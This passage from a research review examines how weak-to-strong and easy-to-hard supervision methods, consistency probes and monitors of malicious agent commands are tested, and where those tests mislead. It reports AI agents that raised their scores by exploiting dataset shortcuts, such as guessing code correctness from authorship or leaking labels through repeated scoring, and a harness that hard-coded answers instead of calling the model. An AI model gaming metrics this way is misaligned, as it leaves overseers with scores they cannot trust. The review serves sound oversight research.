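Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion, which their different measure of difficulty doesn't fully explain. Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by the loss of smaller models, and easy data still recovered most of the gap.

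The measure of difficulty affects how far apart the easy and hard sets are for a model. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.34 between human ratings and Rasch difficulty, using 35 models and 2,000 mathematics questions. Suppose that human and model difficulty both follow a bell curve and have about this correlation. The easiest and hardest 30 per cent of questions by human rating would then differ by about 2.3 standard deviations in human difficulty but only about 0.8 in model difficulty. If the questions were instead sorted into ten bins by model difficulty, the easiest and hardest bins would differ by about 3.5 standard deviations in model difficulty. Kordi and colleagues therefore probably tested much larger differences in model difficulty than most experiments that sort questions by human rating.

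When Hase and colleagues tested models on college science questions, the SGR was 74 per cent with eighth-grade examples in the prompt and 57 per cent with third-grade ones. Both groups of researchers saw generalisation weaken as the gap in difficulty widened, though third-grade questions were still surprisingly useful.

Experiments that use the same dataset can also differ in how far apart their easy and hard questions are. Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems from MATH, so even their easiest bin would count as hard in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

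The difference in baselines explains more of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model trained to predict text but not to answer questions. Across all of GSM8K, it scored 4.8 per cent with no examples and 56.2 per cent with eight. A few easy examples can produce much of an improvement like this by showing the model how to set out its reasoning. However, Hase and colleagues also tried trivial examples in the right format for MMLU and StrategyQA, and found that format alone couldn't account for their results. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions, so easy examples had less to add.

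Kordi and colleagues also reported the change in accuracy, whereas the earlier researchers reported a share of the available improvement. On ARC, training on easy or hard bins didn't help, so there was almost no gap to recover. This is compatible with the earlier finding that easy data did 96 per cent as well as hard data on ARC, since easy questions can't be expected to help when hard ones don't. They did not test models on the bin they had trained on, so readers have no ceiling for the hardest bin and can't calculate its SGR.

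The amount and type of training may also matter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the best difficulty for training data rises with the amount of data. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, training on easy problems improved a model's accuracy on easy problems but reduced it on hard ones. Very hard training data reduced accuracy at every difficulty level when there was too little of it. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several training methods and found that training on easy problems helped with hard ones under every method except plain supervised training, which Kordi and colleagues used. Supervised training can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the methods in the 2024 experiment was also supervised. That method used far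 fewer updates to the model, which might have left more of the model's existing knowledge intact.

The most likely explanation is that a small amount of easy data helps a model use skills it already has, while longer training on a narrow range of difficulty adapts the model to that range. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this. A better test would take one model and one set of questions, sort the questions by both measures, and train on equal numbers of easy and hard ones.

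Researchers reporting an easy-to-hard result should state who found the questions hard, how they measured difficulty, and where they drew the line between easy and hard. They should give the supervisor's accuracy on both sets, since they assume that the easy labels are reliable and the hard ones are not. They should also give the usual raw accuracies for both sets. Without these figures, a reader cannot tell whether "easy data recovered 90 per cent of the gap" refers to a large increase in difficulty or almost none.

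### Hard to solve or hard to check

Suppose a supervisor can't find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. If a model proposes 89 and 97, the supervisor can check the answer with one multiplication. The question is hard for the supervisor to solve, but the supervisor will never approve a wrong answer to it.

Questions that are hard to answer but easy to check are poor stand-ins for the work that people struggle to supervise. As with formal proofs, a developer could simply reward every answer that passes the check, without needing any generalisation from easy questions. By contrast, anyone can write "this experiment shows that the model is safe", but it is hard to find out whether that's true.

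Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but how much easier depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine datasets, then had models judge the solutions. They measured how much more often the accepted answers were correct than all the answers taken together. The difference was largest for tasks involving mathematics or logic, such as Sudoku, where each row, column and box of a finished grid can be checked against the rules. A factual question offers no similar check, because someone who doesn't know the answer will usually struggle to recognise it.

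Even very hard mathematics may be easier to check than to solve. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged steps in solutions to open-ended problems correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. This is encouraging for the supervision of mathematical work. Sun and colleagues' method relies on evaluation being easier than generation, and this result also means that they tested it on a subject where that assumption is especially likely to hold.

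For some tasks, producing an answer is easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this can happen when there are many correct answers. The person producing an answer needs only one that works, while the checker must be able to judge any answer submitted. A programmer can write a simple program in a familiar style and be fairly confident that it works, yet fail to find the flaw in somebody else's elaborate version. Using a more capable checker may not help. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on hard problems, models that were better at solving were not noticeably better at checking.

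An experimenter can find out whether a set of questions is hard to solve or hard to check by having the supervisor do both. Suppose the supervisor solves 20 per cent of the problems unaided but correctly accepts or rejects 98 per cent of proposed answers. Then there is hardly any supervision gap for a method to overcome. If the supervisor judges only 60 per cent of the answers correctly, and mostly errs by approving wrong ones, the test is much closer to the case that matters. The proposed answers should include some from a model trained to win the supervisor's approval, since those are the hardest to judge.

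## Do results on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

A method that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions nobody can answer, because the two sets differ in ways that could affect the method. Researchers have identified several of these differences and built some of them into new tests in 2025 and 2026. Failures on checkable questions tend to carry over to uncheckable ones better than successes do.

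### Imitation and remembered answers

Burns and colleagues describe two ways their weak-to-strong experiment may be easier than the problem it represents. They call these imitation saliency and pretraining leakage.

A feature is salient to a model if it stands out in the model's internal activity. "What a person would say about this" is probably very salient to a language model, because the model learned by predicting human writing. If people label the training questions, that feature matches every label, including the wrong ones. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, so copying the supervisor may be a smaller problem in the experiment than it will be when the supervisors are people.

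Pretraining leakage means the strong model may already have read the answers. SciQ, one of the language datasets, consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think GPT-4's training text very likely included similar ones. If so, the weak labels only have to prompt the model to use answers that people wrote down. Nobody has written down answers to questions beyond human ability, so a model would have had to work them out, perhaps during reinforcement learning, and such knowledge might be harder to draw out.

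Leakage might also change which method looks best. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage improves the results of prompting more than those of further training, since prompting may work especially well on tasks the model has seen before.

An experiment with image models tested whether weak-to-strong generalisation depends on leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students had learned from pictures with DINO, a method that uses no labels. The students became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, although its labels were the first they had seen. So a strong model can generalise beyond its supervisor without having read the answers. But people easily recognise objects in photographs, and that ability may be much easier to draw out of a model than a judgement no person can make.

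### True tasks and training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. They distinguish the true task, which is the work an AI agent is meant to do, from the training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that learned to predict those results might understand what makes models honest or dishonest, which would help it design new experiments.

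The agent might also learn only about the existing tests. If a model answers honestly whenever it recognises a test and lies at other times, the agent could predict the model's test results perfectly without knowing how to design an experiment that catches the model lying.

To find out which has happened, somebody has to judge the agent's experiments, and the reason for using a proxy was that nobody can do this reliably. Bowkis and colleagues break the hope of transfer into three claims:

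1. Performance on the training proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
2. That connection survives the change from training to deployment.
3. Performance itself, on either task, survives the same change.

In the honesty example, the first claim fails if agents that predict test results well are no better than others at designing experiments. The second fails if they are better at designing experiments about today's models but not about the next generation. The third fails if the next generation is so unfamiliar that the agents get worse at both tasks.

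Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the change to deployment, because developers have promising ways to deal with it, such as continuing to train the agent on deployment data. That could keep the agent good at predicting test results, since every new test supplies a correct answer to learn from. It is less obvious how this training would help the agent design experiments, because deployment data doesn't include correct answers to the true task.

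To validate a training proxy, researchers could learn to predict generalisation well enough that they no longer need to grade the true task, or they could get better at grading it, for instance through scalable oversight. Experiments with answer keys help mainly with prediction, by showing which changes in the questions cause a method to fail.

### Consistency without truth

A method can fail by finding something other than the truth. Researchers first showed this in detail for contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

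CCS writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe of the model's internal activity then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for two opposite answers. The second term rewards confidence, since the probe could otherwise minimise the loss by giving 0.5 to every answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0.25.

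Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy these conditions as well as knowledge does. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question contains the word "river", and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although the probe would have learned nothing about which answers are true. So a low loss can't show that CCS has found knowledge. Which feature it finds depends on what stands out in the model's activity.

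Farquhar and colleagues created settings in which unsupervised methods found a prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble, for example in separating what the model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe. The worry about imitation is closely related, because human opinions are also fairly consistent, and a method that looks for consistency could find those opinions instead of the model's knowledge.

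In a summary of the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues estimate a chance of over 95 per cent that CCS won't directly help with alignment, but only a 70 per cent chance that the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency won't.

### Three harder tests

Canavan and colleagues extended this work in February 2026 to more methods and more realistic data. They argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient because no other feature is more salient than the truth, about half the training statements are true, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets without these conveniences.

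The experiments used two sizes of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The tests with added features and unbalanced mathematics data used the model with 8 billion parameters, the test with unanswerable questions used the one with 70 billion, and a test on computer commands used both. Every method gives each statement a truth score without letting the model write out any reasoning.

| Method | How it scores statements | Correct labels used |
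|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (baseline) | Compares how likely the model is to answer "true" or "false" | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The model labels examples, which go into the prompt for the next round of labelling | None |
| CCS probe | Looks for consistent, confident answers | None |
| PCA probe | Uses the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" versions differ most variably | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy questions |
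| Prompt with correct examples (ceiling) | Shows the model correctly labelled examples | Hard questions |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | Learns from correct labels | Hard questions |

The other baselines were prompts with randomly labelled examples and probes pointing in random directions.

#### Features more salient than truth

The first dataset uses school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the method has to pick the correct one. In one version, the prompt mentions that a professor favours one of the two answers. In others, the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, or rewrote it in the past or future tense. They chose which solution to favour or alter at random, so these changes gave no clue to the correct answer.

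Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the professor gave an opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

The professor in this test is right only half the time, so a method that follows the professor does no better than guessing. Real experts are right much more often, so a method that repeats their opinions could score well and still fail wherever they are wrong.

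LIAR, one of two other datasets with naturally occurring features, consists of political statements labelled as factually correct or not and, independently, as left- or right-leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The same was true when the prompt was about factual correctness, except for one type of ensemble that combined many PCA probes. The easy-to-hard probe failed here too, so training it on true and false statements about numbers did not direct it towards factual correctness in political statements.

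Civil Comments contains comments posted on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except the bootstrapped prompt matched the toxicity labels about as well or better.

The salience explanation is plausible but partly circular. The methods found political leaning, and the researchers infer from this that it is more salient than factual correctness. If they measured salience independently before running the methods, they could predict which datasets will cause problems.

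#### Unbalanced training data

Training data for finding rare failures will consist mostly of harmless examples. This could be a problem for CCS and PCA because they subtract the average internal activity for all the "Yes" versions from the activity for each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Without this step, the main difference between the two sets would be the word "Yes" or "No".

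Suppose one measurement of the model's activity is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. If half the solutions are correct, the "Yes" versions average 0, so subtracting the average changes nothing. If every solution is incorrect, the measurement is $-1$ for every "Yes" version, and subtracting the average leaves 0 for all of them. The "No" versions also all become 0, so the training data no longer contains information about truth.

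The mathematics results only partly fit this reasoning. CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected. But they did at least as well as with balanced data when every solution was incorrect, which surprised the researchers.

The more realistic test uses Ctrl-Z, a collection of ten-step command sequences that AI agents ran on a computer. In the safe sequences the agent worked on its assigned job, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran dummy malware. The researchers used 3,438 sequences from 157 jobs, and no job appeared in both the training and the test data. Safe sequences made up 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the training data.

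The researchers measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen safe sequence as safer than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 99 or 100 per cent safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model. It wasn't trained on the command sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. With the smaller model it reached only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 with that model when the data was balanced.

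Even at 0.87, false alarms would make the scores hard to use if attacks were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores for malicious and safe sequences follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that caught 80 of the attacks would also flag about 2,240 safe sequences, so only about 3 per cent of the flagged sequences would be malicious.

The dataset also contains a clue unrelated to malice. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58 per cent of the safe sequences, but no steps in the malicious ones. A method that detected only the weaker model's work, and treated all other sequences alike, would get an AUROC of $0.58 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.79$, which is higher than almost every method's actual score with unbalanced data. There is no evidence that the easy-to-hard probe relied on this clue, but its score of 0.87 doesn't prove that it recognised attacks.

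The unsupervised methods did poorly on these data even when half the sequences were safe, so imbalance isn't the only difficulty. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, attributes the poor results to salient features such as length. But the full paper reports that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so the cause remains unclear.

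#### Questions without a definite answer

A useful method should be confident only when the model has good reason to be. To test this, the researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. The ideal method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and opinions in between.

They measured confidence by how widely the scores spread. Let $G$ be the scores for mathematics, $P$ the scores for political opinions, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages. Relative confidence on mathematics is

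$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

If the two sets of scores have the same average and variance, relative confidence is 50 per cent. If the variance is 4 for mathematics and 1 for politics, it rises to 80 per cent. The last term in the denominator lowers relative confidence for a method that only separates the two subjects. If the variances are still 4 and 1 but the averages are 4 points apart, it falls to 31 per cent.

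Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60 per cent relative confidence. The probe trained on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for every opinion, showed that the model could do much better. CCS mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics. The bootstrapped prompt ranked the mathematics well but was equally confident on politics, and its labels became consistent with one another by classifying all the liberal opinions as correct.

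#### Two attempted remedies

The researchers tried combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. A CCS probe trained on the hard questions might find several candidate features, and labels for easy questions might rule out the wrong ones. In the simplest version, one probe minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and its errors on the easy ones.

They also tried ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. One version weights each new probe positively if it mostly agrees with the ensemble so far and negatively if it doesn't. This won't help if most of the probes have learned the same wrong feature.

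Another version combines both remedies by giving more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions. The weight is proportional to $e^{(A-0.5)/0.1}$, where $A$ is the probe's AUROC on the number comparisons, so a probe that scores 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one that scores 0.7. But a probe that does well on number comparisons may not detect false political claims.

Neither remedy worked reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes separated facts from political leaning in LIAR, but did not separate toxicity from explicitness in Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried another group's data preparation method, designed to reduce the effect of misleading features, but it made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the professor gave an opinion.

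#### Limits of the study

The study did not include weak-to-strong methods or any method that adjusts the language model's own parameters. Its results therefore don't show how the confidence loss, or the unsupervised method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues with its final training step, would perform on the same data. The researchers also didn't consider a model that deliberately interferes with the method.

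Some of the datasets are artificial. Few people would mix school mathematics with political opinions, and the sharp contrast made it easier for CCS to sort statements by subject. The researchers consider most of their datasets much more realistic than those in earlier similar tests, but they warn that a method could pass all three tests and still fail on a real task for a reason nobody had thought of.

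### A supervisor on unfamiliar ground

The usual experiments are also simpler than real supervision because the weak supervisor labels questions similar to those it learned from. People supervising very capable models will have to judge unfamiliar work, much as a radiologist may have to read scans from a new type of machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) therefore trained weak models on one set of data and had them label a different set.

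The first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a version of it with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog. AlexNet learned from the clean photographs and labelled the damaged ones, and a stronger model then learned from those labels. When all the photographs were clean, the stronger model recovered about three-quarters of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. When AlexNet labelled damaged photographs, the stronger model was less accurate than AlexNet for 11 of the 19 kinds of damage.

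That figure of 11 is an average over two versions of the experiment. Recovery was negative for 6 kinds of damage in the version that used AlexNet unchanged, and for 14 in the version that first retrained AlexNet's final layer. Many of these losses were under one percentage point of accuracy. More importantly, the student gained almost nothing from most kinds of damaged photograph, although correct labels would have made it far more accurate.

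The researchers found the same pattern with naturally occurring changes. The table gives percentage accuracy, with clean ImageNet photographs for comparison. RAVEN is the researchers' own method.

| Images | What changed | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Location of the camera | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
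| Satellite images | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

RAVEN uses several weak models. The student first trains on images that they all label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each model while it trains on the rest. It usually ends up giving the most weight to the most accurate model, without being told which labels are correct. Jeon and colleagues' explanation for this assumes that the weak models' combined answer resembles the best model's. If most of the models shared a mistake, the student would presumably give more weight to the ones that made it. The researchers acknowledge that their weak models mostly differed only in their random starting points, which may not capture the variety among human experts.

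RAVEN improved on the best alternative by a reported 55 per cent on images, but this is a relative figure. The average share of the gap recovered rose from 10 to 16 per cent, so most of the gap remained.

Unfamiliar data did less damage in some of the text experiments. When the weak models had been trained to judge whether replies were helpful but were used to judge whether replies were harmless, the student recovered 22 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent when they had been trained on harmlessness. However, the student had three times as many training examples in the first case, which may have hidden some of the damage.

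The study also can't separate the effect of unfamiliar data from the effect of an inaccurate supervisor. The damaged photographs are unlike those AlexNet learned from, but the damage also makes it less accurate. With one kind of noise, it labelled only about 5 per cent of the photographs correctly. A comparison with an equally inaccurate supervisor that had learned from similar photographs would show whether unfamiliar data causes errors that are especially hard to overcome.

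### What failure and success can show

These studies are evidence that checkable experiments are worth doing. Canavan and colleagues could tell that the methods were following a professor or a political position only because they had the correct labels. Burns and colleagues point out that their kind of experiment can be run on almost any task and pair of models, and that success could be useful before anyone builds a model that exceeds human ability. For instance, if GPT-3-level supervision were enough to align GPT-4, developers would need less expert labour now.

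Failures on checkable questions are usually more informative than successes. Suppose a researcher thinks that a method has a 30 per cent chance of working on the real task. A method that works there would pass the checkable test 95 per cent of the time, because the test is easier. One that doesn't work there would still pass 60 per cent of the time, because the test leaves out some of the difficulties. (All these figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the researcher should then conclude that

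$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.40,$$

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.05}{0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.05.$$

Passing raises the estimate from 30 to 40 per cent, while failing lowers it to 5.

A successful test supports claims only about conditions that it shares with the intended use. For example, the best result on the language datasets in 2023 shows that a confidence loss can recover most of the gap when the supervisor is a small model, the training data are roughly balanced and every question has a definite answer. The result is weak evidence about a supervisor whose errors the student can easily predict. It provides almost no evidence about questions with no definite answer, because the datasets contained no such questions.

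Inferring from a failed test that a method doesn't work depends on the test being easier than the real task in every way that matters to the method. If a flaw in the test made a working method pass only 70 per cent of the time, a failure would lower the researcher's estimate that the method works from 30 per cent to just 24. Several kinds of flaw can have this effect.

The model in the test may be too small to show how well a method works on larger ones. The easy-to-hard probe did poorly at recognising malicious commands with the 8-billion-parameter model but was the best method with the 70-billion-parameter one. The confidence loss was slightly worse than plain training for smaller students but much better for the largest. Someone who had tested only small models might have abandoned both methods. Larger models don't always help, as the chess results showed, so experimenters need to test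 several sizes and see whether results improve or worsen as the models grow.

The test may also be harder than the real task. A developer would be unlikely to rely on a supervisor that is wrong 95 per cent of the time, so a method's failure with such a supervisor is weak evidence of how it would do with competent people. The test's rules can also be too strict. Canavan and colleagues did not let their methods use the proportion of harmless examples in the training data, but a company monitoring its own agents would know that attacks are rare and could adjust for that. For example, the researchers suggest labelling the training data roughly with a simple prompt and then selecting a more balanced sample.

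A method may fail because of something that exists only in the test. CCS separated mathematics from politics, but a developer whose questions all concerned one subject would not have that problem. An experimenter could remove the suspected cause and rerun the method before drawing a conclusion. If it then works, the remaining question is whether real data contain anything similar.

Finally, the model may not know the answers. In one of Jeon and colleagues' medical tests, the supervisor scored 25.7 per cent and the strong model scored only 27.6 per cent after training on correct labels. No method could have drawn much knowledge out of that model, so a poor result there doesn't count against the method. If a model scores well after training on correct labels but poorly with the method, the method is a much more likely cause. Even then, the fault may lie in one version of the method rather than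 the whole approach, which is why Farquhar and colleagues were much surer about CCS than about consistency methods in general.

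## Can a method score well by exploiting the test set?

A dataset may contain patterns that reveal the correct answers, so a method can score close to the ceiling while learning nothing from its supervisor. This happened in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April 2026 experiment with AI agents. Choosing the best of many scored attempts also made that experiment's results harder to interpret.

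### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, to maximise the performance gap recovered (PGR). The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The agents worked separately but shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight the training examples receive.

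The researchers built three sets of yes/no questions. They tested students on questions like those used in training (in-distribution) and on questions that were harder or came from a different source (out-of-distribution).

| What the student judges | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
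| Whether a mathematical solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program works | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat questions. The methods were plain training on weak labels, training only on labels the supervisor was confident about, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

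The comparison favoured the agents, because the people tuned published methods while the agents could invent new ones and request as many scores as they liked. The 0.97 score is also the highest of many on the same test questions, so some of it may be luck.

Many of the agents' ideas were reasonable, though. One method with a PGR of 0.93 gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with the results of contrast-consistent search (CCS), then adjusted the student to give confident verdicts that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. The complexity of the agents' methods also levelled off after an early rise, while PGR continued to improve.

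Without the different starting suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress. Even so, Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that they reached almost three times the human score. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of research steps also hurt their results.

### Patterns that reveal the answers

The agents developed their methods on the chat questions because they kept finding ways to solve the other two sets without using the supervisor or the student's own knowledge.

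In the mathematics set, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. One agent therefore ignored the supervisor and told the student to always choose the most common answer.

Which model had written a program was a less obvious clue. The researchers had collected programs from several language models so that no one model's style would bias the results. They had also made sure that half the programs worked at every level of difficulty, so the agents couldn't use difficulty to guess which ones worked. But the share of working programs still differed between models. The agents learned to group programs by the model that had written them, and worked out which groups contained more working programs.

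Suppose that two models each wrote half the programs, and that 80 per cent of the first model's programs work but only 20 per cent of the second's. Half of all the programs work, so the labels are balanced. Yet a rule that approves everything by the first model and rejects everything by the second is right 80 per cent of the time, without checking any code. If the supervisor is right 65 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 85 per cent, the rule's PGR is

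$$\frac{80-65}{85-65} = 0.75.$$

Agents also wrote unit tests and ran the programs. This is a sensible way to review code, but it doesn't show how to supervise work that can't be checked with tests. Repeated scoring also leaked information about the correct labels.

Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to prevent them. The chat questions seemed harder to exploit, which may mean that they contain fewer shortcuts or that nobody has noticed the shortcuts yet.

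Whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on what the method is for. Taking the most common of many answers is a reasonable way to solve a mathematics problem, and Sun and colleagues used a weighted version of it. But it is a poor way to judge whether an AI system is safe if most models make the same mistake about safety, because the most common answer will then be wrong.

### Why the out-of-distribution questions didn't help

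Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and code sets also scored well on the out-of-distribution questions. Testing on unfamiliar questions should identify methods that have learned only the quirks of their training data, but it didn't in this experiment because the unfamiliar questions had the same quirks.

Suppose the test in the invented example moves to harder problems, on which 75 per cent of the first model's programs work and 25 per cent of the second's. The authorship rule's accuracy drops to 75 per cent. If the supervisor's accuracy drops to 60 per cent and the ceiling to 80 per cent, the rule's PGR is still 0.75. The method would appear to generalise perfectly from easy problems to hard ones.

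The problems had become harder, but a program's style still revealed which model had written it. To expose the authorship rule, the experimenter would need programs from other models, or programs whose authorship was unrelated to their correctness.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found a similar problem in a different kind of automated research, in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrites a model's harness (the prompts, tools and code around it) to raise the model's score on a set of development questions. They audited the new harness, disabled anything that exploited a quirk of the questions, and measured how much of the gain disappeared. They also compared the gain with what the old harness achieved with as much computing power as the new one.

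In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, exploiting quirks explained 54 per cent of the gain on average and extra computing explained 14 per cent. The most extreme cases came from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The harness for the smallest model grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and completed every development task without calling the model. It contained a table of the likely locations of 47 kinds of object, and fixed recipes such as using the fridge to cool things.

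Ding and colleagues also tested the harnesses on questions the agent had not used for development. The results didn't always match the audit.

| Model and questions | Gain in development (points) | Share of gain due to exploiting quirks | Worse than the old harness on held-out questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, mathematics | 48.6 | 100% | No |
| Qwen3-8B, household tasks | 64.0 | 100% | No |
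| Qwen3.6-27B, programming | 8.3 | 0% | Yes |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, programming | 12.5 | 0% | Yes |

In the first two rows, the whole gain came from quirks, but the held-out score didn't fall below that of the original harness. Held-out questions from the same source can share those quirks. In mathematics, for example, different systems kept exploiting the same pattern in which answer choice was correct. In the last two rows, the auditors found nothing suspicious, but the improvement didn't carry over to the held-out questions. The gains were smaller, and the agent had kept the best of several versions, so luck may explain them. An experimenter therefore needs to inspect the method as well as test it on new questions.

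### What transferred

Wen, Qiu and colleagues took two of the ideas that agents had developed on the chat questions and applied them to mathematics and code. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

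This is better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents had not designed either idea around the new questions. The researchers did allow the settings, though not the method, to change for each dataset, so the test isn't completely clean. Both datasets also had known shortcuts. A method that groups similar examples might accidentally detect a program's authorship, even if it was designed for chat replies.

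The third test applied the method to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and a set of human preferences between chat replies. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees. It then trains the student on corrected labels and uses the trained student to correct them again. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

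According to the researchers' own account, the method in this test had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat questions, although Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

The researchers think the student's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked Sonnet 4 to choose between replies A and B in a single token, and the two probabilities were usually close. They suspect that this question didn't elicit all of the model's relevant knowledge, and that letting the model reason before choosing might have helped.

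The researchers didn't try that, so their explanation is untested. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so any of them might be responsible. It would help to run the same method on Sonnet 4 with the original chat questions, and on the small models with the production data. They also report the gain in points rather than as a PGR, so readers can't tell how much of the possible improvement it represents.

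### How much repeated scoring matters

A method can overfit a set of questions even if the questions contain no general shortcut. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives an example involving AI agents that operate computers. Testing such an agent on 107 tasks is slow, so the researchers asked a coding agent to find a way to predict the full score from only 32 tasks. The coding agent had results from six models. To score each prediction method, the researchers fitted it to the results from five models and measured its error on the sixth, repeating this for each model in turn.

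Over 34 attempts, the average error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The researchers also tested every attempt on a seventh model, whose results the coding agent never saw. The error on that model rose from 3.90 points to 4.00, so the apparent improvement did not carry over to a new model.

Repeated scoring on the same data doesn't always lead to overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and predicting human preferences. The agents could score up to several hundred attempts on a validation set, but their results on separate held-out data improved at almost the same rate as their validation results. They overfitted reliably only when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score above all else. In that case, the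 validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The coding agent had six models to fit, while most of Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. It is much harder to find a method that happens to suit thousands of examples and no others.

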